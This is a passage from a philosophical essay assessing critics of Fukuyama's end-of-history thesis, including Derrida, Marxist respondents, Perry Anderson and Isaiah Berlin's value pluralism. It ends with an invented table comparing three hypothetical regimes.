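Derrida also looks for an open future in a text by Kojève, whose reading of Hegel Fukuyama had adopted. The text is a long footnote about life after history, which Kojève added to his lectures. He wrote that several trips to the United States and the Soviet Union between 1948 and 1958 had convinced him that the American way of life was the post-historical one. Americans could have whatever they liked without working more than they wished, so he concluded that human beings were becoming contented animals again. He changed his mind after going to Japan in 1959. He thought the Japanese had found a way to remain human after history through "snobbery", a devotion to form for its own sake, and he now expected the West to become Japanese. Derrida makes fun of this, calling it a French speciality to come back from a quick trip with firm conclusions about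 a country whose language one can't speak.

Derrida thinks readers have neglected the last sentence of the footnote, where Kojève writes that post-historical man "must" go on detaching forms from their contents. The French verb, *doit*, can mean "must" or "should". Derrida concentrates on this verb and sets aside what the task is. Someone who has a duty has not yet fulfilled it, so he has a future, and Derrida thinks that future brings some history with it. He concludes that "the historicity of history begins" where one concept of history ends. He adds that Fukuyama takes no interest in this conclusion.

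This ingenious reading of Kojève gives Derrida an answer to the prediction of an "eternal present", but it is a weak objection to Fukuyama, who doesn't need that prediction. At the end of history in Fukuyama's sense, citizens would still have to bring up children and pay taxes. Their duties would require a future, but not one in which the basic principles of government change. The duty in the footnote is also a duty to *continue* doing something.

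Derrida's memory of prison in Prague is more useful. In 1981 he thought the barbarism there "could last for centuries", but it lasted eight more years. Derrida says that philosophers of his generation had absorbed theories about the end of history by the early 1960s, yet nobody could use them to predict when the communist states would collapse, even a few months ahead. *The Time of Marx*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, interprets the memory the same way and adds that Thatcher and Reagan took credit for events they had not predicted.

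In 1981 Derrida could see nothing that would end communist rule, just as many people in 1992 could see nothing that would replace liberal democracy. His experience shows that being unable to imagine an order's successor is poor evidence that the order is final. But it doesn't show that liberal democracy will have a successor, or that there could be a better one. It also doesn't show that the future is open rather than just unknown, because Czechoslovak communism may already have been doomed in 1981 without Derrida noticing.

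### The Marxist replies

Derrida's claim to the Marxist inheritance irritated many Marxists. In *Reconciling Derrida*, the critic Aijaz Ahmad (1994) approves of much of Derrida's diagnosis of Europe but calls his proposal an "anti-politics". The charge best fits the New International, Derrida's name for an alliance without party, country or common class that opposes the new world order.

Derrida does, however, discuss institutions. He wants international law to cover the world economy as well as relations between states. He cautiously welcomes humanitarian intervention and accepts that an international body might have to limit the power of private economic forces. But he doesn't explain who would achieve these political aims against resistance, a role Marxists had given to the organised working class.

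Ahmad's lecture reappeared in *Ghostly Demarcations* (Derrida, Eagleton and colleagues, 1999), the main collection of responses to the book. Its editor, Michael Sprinker, combined nine essays with a long reply by Derrida, "Marx & Sons". In his introduction, Sprinker calls the value of the political party the most pressing issue between Derrida and his critics.

Ahmad also asks why Derrida is in mourning, since Derrida says he opposed the Soviet Union and the Communist parties for some forty years. Ahmad's unkind answer is that Derrida had hoped deconstruction would succeed Marxism, and is upset that the free-market right did so instead. He has a better point about Fukuyama. Deconstructionists routinely announce the end of all grand narratives, and Ahmad considers Fukuyama's announcement of an end "much less naive" as philosophy than theirs. That criticism is fair of some of Derrida's followers,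 but not of Derrida himself, who insists that people must hold on to the desire for emancipation "more than ever".

Terry Eagleton, a British literary theorist, accuses Derrida of wanting a "Marxism without Marxism". He compares Derrida to a liberal Anglican who keeps the spirit of Christianity but not God, the divinity of Christ or the resurrection. Eagleton argues that one could admire the spirit of the Huns on the same terms while deploring what they did. In his view, Derrida awaits a Messiah who had better not do "anything as determinate as coming".

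Eagleton has a serious complaint behind the jokes. He thinks a genuine radical wants to win and stop being in opposition, while someone who distrusts every achieved order won't know what to do when his own side takes power. His example is the African National Congress, which won South Africa's first democratic election in 1994. Gaon quotes a related complaint by the literary theorist Gayatri Spivak about Derrida's "messianism without content".

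In "Marx & Sons", Derrida questions whether his critics share a single Marxism that he could have emptied of content. The Italian philosopher Antonio Negri hopes to find a new theory of being in Marx, whereas the American critic Fredric Jameson writes that Marxism has "never been a philosophy as such". Derrida agrees with neither. He argues that an inheritance contains contradictory demands, so its heirs cannot be faithful to it without also being unfaithful. He also refuses to reserve Marx's inheritance for the "sons of Marx".

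This counters the suggestion that Derrida has taken something that belongs to others, but it is less effective against the complaint that he has kept too little. Heirs may disagree about what an estate contains, but that does not make every selection from it acceptable. Derrida keeps a critical spirit and a promise, but he omits, or at least does not develop, an account of who works for whom and who receives the proceeds, which many Marxists would have considered the most important part to keep.

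Postone develops this into the most substantial of the Marxist criticisms. He observes that Derrida lists ten plagues without explaining whether they are connected, and he thinks several of them are. Governments increasingly managed their economies during the first two-thirds of the twentieth century, then lost much of that control from the early 1970s. This happened in the West under parties of all kinds, and in the East it ended in collapse. Postone argues that such a general pattern needs a general explanation, and that the idea of a spectre is too vague to provide one. He looks instead to the way capitalism imposes its own direction on societies, whatever their governments intend.

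Postone also objects to the way Derrida imagines change. Derrida suspects that any account of history's direction will close off the future, so he can picture something fundamentally new only as an unexpected break. Postone replies that any new order has to grow out of tensions and struggles in the existing one, even if its founders believe they are leaping out of history. A critic should therefore identify what in the present makes a different future possible. Postone is asking for an account of what is possible, not a forecast of what is likely, so it would not be enough for Derrida to answer that nobody identified the events of 1989 in advance. Postone's demand is reasonable, and Derrida doesn't meet it, since *Specters of Marx* gives readers no particular reason to think that something better than liberal democracy could exist.

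Jameson is more sympathetic. In his essay for the collection, he takes the spectre to mean that the living present is less self-sufficient than it seems, and that people would be unwise to count on its solidity. He also thinks the messianic belongs to times such as the 1980s and 1990s, when radical change seems unthinkable. Nobody needs it during a revolution, when people can see change all around them. On this reading, the lack of content that annoyed Eagleton reflects a political situation in which there was little definite to hope for.

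Jameson's interpretation makes Derrida's position more appealing but narrower. It treats the messianic as a hope suited to bad decades, whereas Derrida means a universal structure of experience. Derrida also rejected a utopian reading, calling the messianic "anything but utopian" because it requires people to interrupt the present course of things. Bensaïd takes up this phrase.

### Good and bad arrivals

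Derrida asks for "hospitality without reserve" toward a newcomer, with nothing asked in return. Mussolini, who took power in Italy in 1922, was a newcomer whom few people had foreseen, and he interrupted the course of Italian politics. If the future matters because it is open, it is unclear on what grounds Derrida can object to such an arrival. Eagleton similarly reminds people who admire marginal groups that fascists have been a marginal group too.

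Derrida acknowledges this danger. He writes that the disjointed time in which justice becomes possible is also "the very possibility of evil", which nobody has any guarantee of avoiding. Without that risk, he thinks, there would be only "the necessity of the worst". He seems to mean that if a future were guaranteed, people could only carry it out, and nobody could do justice to anyone. This may explain why a free society can't rule out every bad arrival, but it gives no reason to welcome one or to be neutral between Mussolini and his opponents.

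In "Marx & Sons", Derrida adds that people who take responsibility neither can nor should be certain that they are right, because with certainty they would merely be following a programme. But a surgeon who is not certain can still have good reasons to operate. In a review that Critchley reports, the political theorist Ernesto Laclau argues that no ethical command follows from undecidability, the condition in which no rule settles what to do. Someone in that condition could decide for democracy or against it.

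In later work, Derrida called the danger autoimmunity, after the disorders in which a body attacks its own defences. *What's to Become of "Democracy to Come"?* explains that he meant a threat to democracy from within. One of his examples was Algeria, where in 1992 the authorities cancelled an election that an Islamist party was about to win. Holding the vote might have ended democracy there, but cancelling it suspended democracy at once. The concept of autoimmunity describes this dilemma accurately but doesn't help anyone choose between the two options.

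*Specters of Marx* contains a better answer, though Derrida doesn't present it as one. An open future must also be open to later arrivals. Mussolini banned the other parties and jailed their leaders, denying everyone else the route he had taken to power. A person who values openness therefore has a reason to oppose him. By the same reasoning, she should prefer institutions that people can criticise, amend and vote out.

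That rule excludes dictators but settles little else. Two countries may be equally easy to reform even though one lets its poor go hungry. The rule also favours liberal democracies, which hold elections, protect dissent and amend their constitutions. Fukuyama could accept it and argue that an order so good at correcting itself will never give people a reason to replace it.

To resist that conclusion, Derrida needs the other part of his promise, the equal standing of every person. With it he can object on behalf of the stateless, who gain nothing from a state that is open only to its own citizens. Critchley proposes a repair along these lines, which joins Derrida's demand for justice toward each singular person to a public procedure for testing norms, of the kind the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas defends. Critchley asks why the move from justice to laws and norms should count as a fault,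 when justice has to take some legal form to reach anybody.

I think including equal standing for everyone in the promise repairs the theory but also changes it, because the promise now has content. Anyone who can deconstruct a definition of justice can deconstruct that content too. Fukuyama also professes the ideal of equal standing.

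## Perry Anderson's case for taking the thesis seriously

Postone wanted critics to identify what in the present makes a different future possible. In "The Ends of History", the long essay that closes *A zone of engagement* (1992), Perry Anderson, a British historian who edited New Left Review for many years, defended Fukuyama against most of his critics on the left. He set critics a harder task than Postone did, arguing that they could refute Fukuyama only with a better system.

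Anderson had been a revolutionary Marxist for about two decades. Gregory Elliott's 1995 profile, *Olympus Mislaid?*, dates Anderson's doubts to the mid-1980s. Sociologists in Max Weber's tradition had produced rival accounts of how societies develop, and what Anderson called the "societal ascendancy of the West" made revolutionary socialism look like a lost cause. By 1992, on Elliott's reading, Anderson agreed with the essentials of Fukuyama's verdict on contemporary history. This was unusual on the left. Dissent's *What Francis Fukuyama Can Teach…And Learn* describes Anderson's essay as "at once critical and admiring", and suggests that many of Fukuyama's other critics had not read his book.

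Anderson was demanding an alternative before he took an interest in Fukuyama. In the early 1980s, according to Elliott, he was already urging Marxists to work out what institutions a future socialism would have. He later held Fukuyama's opponents to the same standard, although his own side had not met it.

### An idea older than the Cold War

Anderson agreed that the collapse of the Eastern bloc had prompted Fukuyama's version of the end of history. But he thought it had a good deal of theory behind it, which readers needed to know to see what was politically at stake. The Spanish edition of the essay, Anderson's *Los fines de la historia* (1995), has chapters on Hegel, Cournot and Kojève, then one on three sequels, one on Fukuyama, and a last one called "Socialism?"

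Anderson opens with a close discussion of *Posthistoire* (1989), in which the German historian Lutz Niethammer surveyed thinkers who believed that history was over, among them Kojève, Martin Heidegger and the nationalist writer Ernst Jünger. Some had placed their hopes in the nation and others in the proletariat. When the project they cared about seemed to collapse, they concluded that history had collapsed too. This explanation does not fit Fukuyama very well, since his side had just won. It fits Anderson, a disappointed revolutionary, rather better, although his disappointment does not show that his view is wrong.

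Hegel contributed less to the thesis than his reputation suggests. According to blackd's *History Never Ended*, Anderson points out that Hegel never used the phrase "end of history". Hegel did describe world history as progress in the consciousness of freedom. Fukuyama could therefore take from him the idea that history has a direction, but needed another source for the claim that it had reached its end.

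Antoine-Augustin Cournot, a nineteenth-century French mathematician whose work on prices anticipated modern economics, is a less obvious ancestor of the thesis. He thought history in the usual sense, where accidents and great individuals matter, was a phase between primitive life and a settled civilisation. Once societies were settled, officials would run them by general rules, and a chronicler would have little to record besides regulations, statistics and appointments. Cournot's forecast needs only good administration, not Hegel's dialectic or a victory for freedom. Fukuyama's sad prediction of economic calculation and technical problem-solving is arguably closer to Cournot than to Hegel.

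Kojève supplied the end state, which he called the "universal and homogeneous state". McCarney borrows Anderson's criticisms of its formalism, abstraction and simplicity. Kojève's model contains only individual citizens and a state that recognises them, with nothing in between. It is so abstract that Kojève could find it in Napoleon's empire, in Stalin's Russia and later in the European Community. A description that fits all of these doesn't pick out liberal democracy. Fukuyama had to make that connection himself and, as McCarney notes, he simply proposed that "we can understand" Kojève's state as liberal democracy.

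Scholars disagree about how well Anderson handled this history. Landa (2011) considers Anderson's comparison of Fukuyama with Hegel and Kojève adequate and sees no need to repeat it. In *Hegel e o fim da história*, Scaldaferro accuses both Anderson and Fukuyama of misunderstanding Hegel.

### Why the usual replies miss

Anderson's defence of Fukuyama depends on how he states the thesis. In a passage quoted in Elliott's *Ends in Sight* (2008), Anderson writes that it requires only the "elimination of any better alternatives" to liberal capitalism, which may itself be far from perfect. On this definition, a critic can be right about everything that is wrong with liberal capitalism without refuting the thesis.

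Paul Hirst, a British social theorist, made several of the usual replies in a 1989 review of Fukuyama's essay for the London Review of Books. He began with Hegel, whom he called a notorious critic of liberalism. Hegel thought representative democracy gave political expression to society's conflicting interests without overcoming them. He preferred a monarchy in which corporate bodies represented the people and a class of civil servants looked after the common good. Hirst found it staggering that anyone would cite Hegel in support of liberal democracy.

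Hirst may be right about Hegel, but this does little to weaken Fukuyama's thesis. Fukuyama admits that he relies on "a new, synthetic philosopher named Hegel–Kojève", and whether anything better than liberal democracy exists doesn't depend on what Hegel thought of it. Hirst's objection would matter only if Fukuyama had no argument except Hegel's authority.

Hirst also listed the failings of the liberal democracies. Governments in Italy and Japan had relied on systematic corruption to stay in power, and Britain's voting system had kept a very partisan government in office on a minority of the votes. American corporations had far more influence than ordinary citizens. He accused Fukuyama of "staggering complacency" for supposing that liberal institutions could settle every problem. Fukuyama had traced black poverty to slavery, and Hirst replied that Fukuyama had "the gall to blame the poor"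 and asked whether all the poor and homeless were descended from slaves.

These are fair criticisms of the countries concerned, and the last one is a fair criticism of Fukuyama. But Anderson had already allowed for them, because he held that the thesis did not require an end to serious social conflict or the repair of every major institution. Elliott adds that inequality, environmental dangers and wars could all get worse and Fukuyama might still be right. The same answer applies to Derrida's ten plagues. Elliott warns the left against the "false consolation" of assuming that a crisis of capitalism will have an anti-capitalist solution. The financial crisis that peaked in the year his book appeared supports his warning, because governments responded by rescuing the banks.

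Hirst's better objection is that Fukuyama has no right to make the continuation of history depend on rivals to liberalism. Liberal institutions could develop, and conflicts over how they should develop might be large enough to count as history. He mentions a revitalised democratic Europe, the defence of the environment, and a world in which all people govern themselves and have a decent standard of living. He also points out that some of the most successful economies of the time, including West Germany, Sweden and Japan, coordinated industry, labour and the state instead of leaving everything to the market.

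Elliott answers arguments of this kind by saying that regulated capitalism is still capitalism, however much welfare it provides. He adds that European social democrats such as Tony Blair and Gerhard Schröder had largely accepted the free-market consensus by the 1990s. Later leaders could reverse that political shift. His first point is a matter of definition, and it makes the thesis very easy to defend, because no reform can count against a system if every successful reform becomes part of it.

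Fukuyama's thesis is about the basic principles of government, so the better question is whether a reform would change one of those principles. Most of Hirst's reforms would not, but one might, which is to have employees and consumers govern large firms as citizens govern a state. Hirst says that a society can't be democratic if "power over the most vital areas of life is beyond public control", and this reform would extend democracy into a part of life that Fukuyama leaves to owners. Whether Fukuyama could accept it as a fuller application of his own ideal depends on how much of the free market that ideal includes, which he never settles.

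Other critics pointed to nationalism and religious fundamentalism, both of which survived 1989. Elliott thinks Fukuyama was right to dismiss them. A nationalist offers a programme for one nation, so he cannot be offering a better order for humanity, and Elliott regards fundamentalism as largely another form of nationalism. Nor do these movements usually oppose capitalism. But Fukuyama's claim about where societies are heading could still be wrong. If every country adopted its own kind of illiberal nationalism, most of humanity would be moving away from liberal democracy, even though no universal rival existed.

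### A system that people could want and build

If these replies fail, a critic has to show that some other system would be better. Elliott, following Anderson, specifies that this system must be non-capitalist and "at once feasible and desirable". Feasibility is usually harder to show, since many people can describe a desirable society.

The British Marxist Alex Callinicos claimed that revolutionary socialism was such an alternative. He argued that the Soviet Union had been a form of state capitalism, so the Cold War was a contest between two kinds of capitalism and its outcome proved nothing about socialism. Elliott shows why this doesn't help. If the Soviet Union was socialist, then socialism was tried and lost. If it was not, then socialism has never existed anywhere and remains what Elliott calls "an inviolate ideal rather than a proven potential", since nobody has shown that it can work.

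Marxists were badly prepared for Anderson's demand, partly because Marx had refused to write what he called recipes for the cook-shops of the future. His refusal was reasonable as long as one believed, as he did, that capitalism itself creates the conditions for communism and the class that will bring it about. But after a century in which capitalism had greatly raised living standards in the developed world and the working class had not overthrown it, few could still count on this. The refusal to describe socialism then left a large gap in the case for it.

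The demand for feasibility applies to liberal capitalism as well. In *De um lado como do outro*, Carvalho compares Anderson with the Brazilian philosopher Paulo Arantes, who also found a good deal of truth in Fukuyama's diagnosis. But Arantes thought that only the core of the world system would enter the promised paradise. If he is right, and if the way the system works keeps everyone else out, then liberal capitalism has not proved feasible as an order for all of humanity. The growth of poor countries since 1992 has made his view less plausible, though environmental limits could reverse that.

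In his final chapter, Anderson asks what might become of socialism, and the question mark in its title is significant because he tends to judge political defeats on a very long scale. Elliott quotes Trotsky, in a passage Anderson had cited with approval, as saying that twenty-five years of deep economic and cultural change weigh less than an hour in a man's life. By that measure, it was too early in 1992 to give a verdict on socialism.

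But an advocate who takes the long view can never be proved wrong, because he can always wait another century. The same is true of Fukuyama when he describes an authoritarian turn as a pause. Elliott is stricter, and thinks one can save Marx's "scientific socialism" from refutation only by postponing the test indefinitely, which he calls cold comfort. He allows that some form of socialism may yet arrive in circumstances nobody can foresee, or that capitalism may ruin itself and everyone else without a successor.

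### Halliday and McCarney

Like Anderson, Fred Halliday, a scholar of international relations who was also one of the writers around New Left Review, took Fukuyama seriously. The two talked after a television discussion of Fukuyama's book in 1992. Halliday thought Fukuyama raised real questions for Marxists and had none of the usual reflexes of academic anti-communism. Fukuyama told Halliday he found it strange that many of his defenders in Europe were Marxists.

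Halliday complained mainly that Fukuyama left things out. Fukuyama mentions ecology and feminism but doesn't deal with either the possibility that human beings will bring about an ecological catastrophe or the different history found in feminism, which liberal democracy hardly touches. He also rests his whole argument on a theory of the mind while ignoring Freud, whose theory of irrational motives was the most influential of the century. None of these omissions points to a rival system, so they don't meet Anderson's test. The omission of Freud could still weaken Fukuyama's argument, because if people often don't know what they want, it is difficult to say that any form of recognition would satisfy them.

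McCarney's essay, published in New Left Review at the end of 1993, was more ambitious. He accepted Fukuyama's starting point and tried to show that it led to a classless society. Hegel's master finds the slave's recognition worthless because he looks down on the slave. McCarney adds that the master can never be sure the slave means it, since the slave has no choice. Recognition is therefore valuable only when it comes freely from someone whose worth we accept. McCarney infers that the quality of recognition falls as inequality rises, and that only a society without structural inequalities, of which class is his main example, could satisfy the desire for it. If so, history can't end in capitalism of any kind, including the authoritarian kind that Fukuyama feared might outperform democracy.

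The doubtful step in McCarney's argument is from slavery to class. A slave must flatter his master, but a poor citizen can tell a rich one what she thinks of him, and her respect is worth something because she is free to withhold it. The argument would be stronger if it were about an employee and a manager who can dismiss her. They are legally equal, yet the manager has good reason to doubt her sincerity. That might justify stronger protection for employees, or worker-owned firms, but not the abolition of all classes.

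McCarney admits that he offers no independent argument for starting from recognition, and that it is difficult to see "how we get from here to there". He has described something that might be desirable without showing that it is feasible, so by Anderson's standard he has no alternative to offer. But if his reasoning were sound, Fukuyama would still have to give up either the claim that recognition drives history or the claim that liberal capitalism can satisfy it. A critic can therefore damage the thesis without offering an alternative, by showing that the liberal order fails by the standard Fukuyama himself chose.

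### Must a critic have a replacement ready?

People object to Anderson's test because they think it lets a bad system off too easily. They can criticize a system without being able to design a better one, just as a tenant can complain about a leaking roof without being able to build a house. Anderson's argument is consistent with this. He is asking what would refute a particular claim, and whether his test is fair depends on which claim that is.

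If the claim is only that nothing better than liberal democracy is available, then a critic who denies it is saying that something better is available, and it is fair to ask her what that is.

The claim that liberal democracy is a final order is much stronger, because it covers everything that people might have reason to adopt in the future. By 1859 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory of gravity, and they had no better theory until Einstein produced one in 1915. They were right to keep using Newton's theory in the meantime, but the lack of an alternative was no reason to call it the last theory of gravity. Similarly, people can have good reason to keep liberal democracy without having good reason to call it final. Anderson's phrase about eliminating better alternatives doesn't distinguish alternatives that are missing now from those that will never exist.

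Hirst saw part of this problem when he asked how anyone could know that the present state of affairs is the most complete freedom possible. He answered that a philosopher could know it only by placing himself above history. This is a good question to raise about the claim of finality, but it is worthless as an argument against the modest claim, since one can compare existing systems without standing above history.

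Requiring a critic to produce a *working* example of an alternative would be unfair, because liberal democracy would once have failed the same test. In 1750 no large country had a government that most adults could vote out of office. A defender of absolute monarchy could have said about democracy what Elliott says about socialism, that it was an ideal and not a proven potential. Elliott's own account of the twentieth century also suggests caution about this test. He describes communism as one product of a capitalist world so divided that it went to war with itself twice in twenty-five years. In 1913 no communist government ruled anywhere, and four years later one ruled Russia. Communism was not a better system, but its sudden appearance shows that a crisis can produce an alternative that was not available beforehand.

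Critics still owe some account of what they want. If they say only that something better may turn up, Fukuyama can agree and keep his thesis. It is reasonable to ask them for more than a bare possibility but less than a working example, and Postone's standard is a good candidate. He asks for reasons to believe that a better order could grow out of the present one, but not for a finished plan. Revolutionaries should also have to say more than philosophers, who risk nothing by merely doubting that liberal democracy is final. Anyone who asks people to give up the institutions they live under should be able to tell them what they will get instead.

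Sakwa (2022) argues in *The end of endism* that Fukuyama's essay diverted attention from the changes under way in the late 1980s to a "rather hollow" philosophical debate about whether liberal capitalism had alternatives. He may be right that more useful conversations were possible at the time, but the question mattered to Anderson and other socialists, who had to decide whether they still had anything to work for.

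### "Renewals"

Anderson returned to the matter in 2000 in "Renewals", the editorial that opened a new series of New Left Review. A few months earlier, protesters had disrupted a meeting of the World Trade Organization in Seattle, and many on the left hoped that a new international movement against capitalism had begun. Anderson was reticent about it. Elliott attributes this reticence to a conflict between Anderson's desire to resist the trend of the times and his determination to describe it accurately.

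The movement had energy and plenty of grievances, but these did not meet the test Anderson had set in 1992, that only a better system would count against Fukuyama's thesis. Elliott remarks that if the movement's anti-capitalist wing succeeded, it would vindicate Marx and contradict Fukuyama, Anderson and the historian Eric Hobsbawm, a communist for most of his life who had also concluded that the socialist era was over. Anderson's position is odd for a Marxist, but it is consistent with his earlier test.

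Elliott largely agrees with him. He writes that, for the first time in more than a century and a half, capitalism no longer has socialism as its shadow. He concludes that an alternative of the kind socialists used to offer is implausible "in any foreseeable future", but not that capitalism is eternal or that the American version will prevail. His forecast concerns only one rival, and is much weaker than Fukuyama's claim that humanity will never have reason to adopt another system.

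## Isaiah Berlin's argument that a perfect society is incoherent

Anderson and Elliott asked whether socialists could describe a better society than liberal democracy. In the 1950s, Isaiah Berlin had asked the more basic question of whether the idea of a perfect society makes sense. Berlin came from a Jewish family in Riga, saw both Russian revolutions of 1917 as a boy in Petrograd, and spent most of his career at Oxford. He made his argument in his inaugural lecture there in 1958, *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin 1969), and restated it more briefly thirty years later in another lecture, *The Pursuit of the Ideal*.

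Berlin opens the 1958 lecture by saying that political theory would hardly exist if people had never disagreed about the ends of life. Where they agree on ends, he says, only questions about means remain, "and these are not political but technical". Fukuyama expected much the same of life after the ideological struggles. Berlin associated such agreement with the Garden of Eden.

Fukuyama could reply that he needs people to agree only on the principles of government, and that citizens of a liberal democracy can go on disagreeing about religion, art and how to live. This is a fair reply, but those principles include more than one value, and Fukuyama admits that two of them, liberty and equality, are in tension. Berlin's argument therefore bears on whether an ideal that combines them could ever be complete.

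### The argument step by step

Berlin argues against monism, the view that all genuine values fit together or reduce to one. He discusses it in a lecture about liberty because governments have used it to justify coercion. If there is one right way to live and the rulers know it, a citizen who resists them must be mistaken about what he wants, so they can claim to be freeing his "true" self when they coerce him. Berlin traced this reasoning from Rousseau through Fichte and Hegel to the communists and fascists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* calls the objections to his account "serious and plausible", but his case against monism doesn't depend on whether he read Rousseau correctly.

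The argument has eight steps, of which the first three are the monist's assumptions:

1. Every genuine question, including the question of how to live, has one true answer. All other answers are errors.
2. There is a dependable way to find these answers, even if nobody knows it yet.
3. The true answers are compatible with one another and form a single whole, because one truth cannot contradict another.
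4. A society that put all the answers into practice would therefore be perfect, and nobody would have reason to change it.
5. But people have many ultimate values, which they pursue for their own sake. Liberty, equality, justice, mercy, knowledge and happiness are examples.
6. Some of these values conflict because of what they are. When they do, it need not be because somebody has misunderstood one of them.
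7. To end such a conflict for good, people would have to change the values so much that they would in effect be abandoning them.
8. So nobody can even conceive of a society that realises all genuine values in full.

Berlin doubted the first two assumptions as well, but his argument depends on rejecting the third. He concludes in *The Pursuit of the Ideal* that a whole in which all good things coexist is "conceptually incoherent", and that calling it unattainable is only a truism. Greater wealth or wisdom, the usual utopian answer, would not let people have everything. A wiser judge would choose better between giving a thief the sentence he deserves and giving him a lighter one, but she still couldn't do both.

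Berlin's view is value pluralism, which holds that there are many genuine ultimate values, that they can conflict, and that no single value ranks them all. He said that he came to it by reading Machiavelli. According to *The One and the Many*, a review of Berlin's essays in First Things, he was struck that Machiavelli wanted to revive the civic virtues of republican Rome and saw that Christian virtues such as humility and the acceptance of suffering would not produce Roman citizens. Machiavelli said that people could not build the state he wanted on the Christian virtues, but he did not say that those virtues were false, and he offered no higher standard for choosing between the two moralities. Until then, Berlin had assumed that true answers to the central questions of life could not conflict.

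Derrida's "democracy to come" also rests on a conflict of this kind. Derrida spoke of a promise that nobody can fully keep. Berlin drew the more ordinary conclusion that people have to make trade-offs, some of which involve a real loss.

### Practice, principle and the lack of a common measure

Berlin thought that only some conflicts of values are permanent. In a 1982 article, the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh attributed to him the view that conflicts between values "cannot in principle be eliminated". Berlin replied in a letter, printed in his *More Explaining*, that this was true of "not all, only some", and added that the point was important.

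A conflict in practice results from circumstances that people might change. Berlin's example is someone who lacks the resources to become both a first-class doctor and a splendid athlete. With more money or time, perhaps he could be both.

A conflict in principle would remain however much money and time people had. Berlin gives the example of spontaneity and careful planning, since nobody can plan an act in detail and also do it on the spur of the moment. Another is Sophocles' Antigone, who can't both bury her brother and obey the ruler who has forbidden it. Some of his other examples are less convincing. He suggests that if Beethoven's art came from a psychological wound, healing the wound might have killed the art. That may be true, but it is a conjecture about psychology, and we can easily imagine a happy Beethoven who composed just as well.

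The conflict between liberty and equality is the most important case for Fukuyama, and Berlin hesitated over it. Parekh had attributed the conflict to the prevailing form of society. Berlin first replied that this might be so, though he thought the conflict went deeper. A few paragraphs later he was firmer, and doubted that either reform or revolution could remove it. Whether liberty and equality conflict depends largely on what the words mean. They conflict in principle if liberty includes the right to leave one's whole fortune to one's children and equality requires that children start life with similar wealth, but not if equality means only that everyone has the same vote.

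Two values are incommensurable when there is no common measure by which to compare them, but they need not conflict. There is no unit for comparing friendship with music, yet a person can have plenty of both. Options can also exclude each other and still share a measure. Two chess players can't both win the same game, but a win is worth one point to either.

The distinction matters because the eight steps rely only on conflict in principle. They show that no society can have everything, but one could still have the best possible mixture. A utilitarian, who measures everything by happiness, could agree with Berlin that mercy and justice conflict and then recommend whatever balance of them makes people happiest. Berlin also needs incommensurability to rule out a single best mixture.

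Scholars disagree about how strong Berlin meant his claim that values are incommensurable to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three readings. On the weakest, values have no numerical measure but still fall into a fixed order of importance, so that justice might always come before comfort. Berlin certainly went further than that. On a moderate reading, no scale or ranking holds in every case, but people can still judge which value matters more in the case before them. On the radical reading, people can't compare the values at all and can only "plump" for one.

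Berlin's letter to Parekh fits the moderate reading better, though his more dramatic passages invite the radical one. In the letter, he writes that people can argue about conflicting values and that they choose among them after having "painfully weighed" them. They could not weigh values that can't be compared at all. The moderate reading also fits his practical advice to soften conflicts through compromise, put avoiding extreme suffering first, and pay attention to the concrete situation. But this reading weakens his case against a best society, because people who can judge well in particular cases might also judge that one society handles its conflicts better than any other they know of.

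### What "incoherent" rules out

Berlin based his pluralism on ordinary experience, where people must choose between ends that seem equally ultimate. He also called it a conceptual truth that some great goods can't coexist. Experience can show that people have never managed to combine certain goods, but a conceptual truth must hold for every possible society, including those nobody has tried. The encyclopedia doubts that Berlin's conceptual claim adds much to the one from experience.

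A reviewer in First Things notes that Berlin once qualified his claim by saying that a perfect society is incoherent "at any rate in terrestrial terms". If the idea were incoherent in the way a round square is, it would be just as incoherent in heaven. The reviewer, writing as a Christian, thinks people can hope for perfection as long as they don't try to bring it about politically before then. Berlin doesn't need to refute this hope, since Fukuyama's thesis concerns governments on earth. His argument only requires that the conflicts hold for human beings roughly as they are. Fukuyama can't easily object to this, because he also relies on a stable human nature.

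The review's more serious complaint is that Berlin can't call several incompatible moralities "true" without falling into relativism. If the Roman morality is only true for Romans and the Christian one for Christians, then nobody can judge any form of government except by its own standards. That would make Fukuyama's thesis pointless, but it would also leave Berlin no grounds for condemning tyranny.

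Berlin answered that a value is genuine only if other people can understand how a human being could live for it. He asked Parekh to imagine creatures whose one aim is to destroy everything blue, with no myth, belief or pleasure behind it. He could not regard them as human. He could understand the Nazis' choices, because they held false beliefs about "sub-men", and he could condemn them without reservation. He held that people everywhere share a core of values that rules out slavery and mass murder, even in cultures that accept them.

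This answer works against crude relativism, the idea that moral views are like a preference for black or white coffee. It works less well when two societies both respect the core but differ about everything else. Berlin has no neutral standard for judging between them, and he would say that none exists.

### New needs

Berlin had another argument against a final society, one that doesn't depend on conflict between values. He held that solving one problem creates a new situation, with needs and problems that nobody could have foreseen. Children who receive the freedom or prosperity their parents struggled for soon forget the old evils, and then face difficulties that the solution itself created.

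Fukuyama's recent account of liberal democracy as cyclical starts from the same observation, but he expects the forgetful generation to return to liberalism. Berlin's argument implies that they may want something liberalism never provided.

This argument is independent of the first. Even if all present values could be reconciled, new ones might appear, and even if needs never changed, mercy would still conflict with justice. The argument from new needs is also less secure, because it generalises from history, and many new problems need no new principles. Better medicine, for example, has left rich countries with many very old people who need pensions and care. Liberal governments can respond to this, well or badly, without ceasing to be liberal. A new need would count against Fukuyama only if liberal principles couldn't accommodate it.

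Religious toleration may be a precedent. Europeans had long assumed that a stable state needed a common religion. After the Reformation divided them, and after much bloodshed, many came to accept that a state could do without one. This changed a principle of government, and few people in 1500 would have thought they needed the change. The example proves nothing about liberal democracy, but it is a reason not to treat the present list of political needs as complete.

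### Three imaginary regimes

An invented example, which neither Berlin nor Fukuyama uses, helps separate the claims. Suppose only three regimes are available, and each has a score out of ten for liberty, equality and belonging.

| Regime | Liberty | Equality | Belonging | Total, equal weights | Total, liberty counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 4 | 18 | 27 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 5 | 19 | 25 |
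| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 17 |

One regime beats another here if it does at least as well on every value and better on at least one. A and B both beat C, since each scores higher in all three columns. Neither A nor B beats the other, because A has more liberty and B has more equality and belonging.

With equal weights, B leads by 19 to 18, but if liberty counts double, A leads by 27 to 25. The two regimes tie when liberty counts for one and a third times as much as each of the other values. So the table doesn't show which regime is better until somebody has chosen the weights, and people who disagree about A and B will probably disagree about the weights too.

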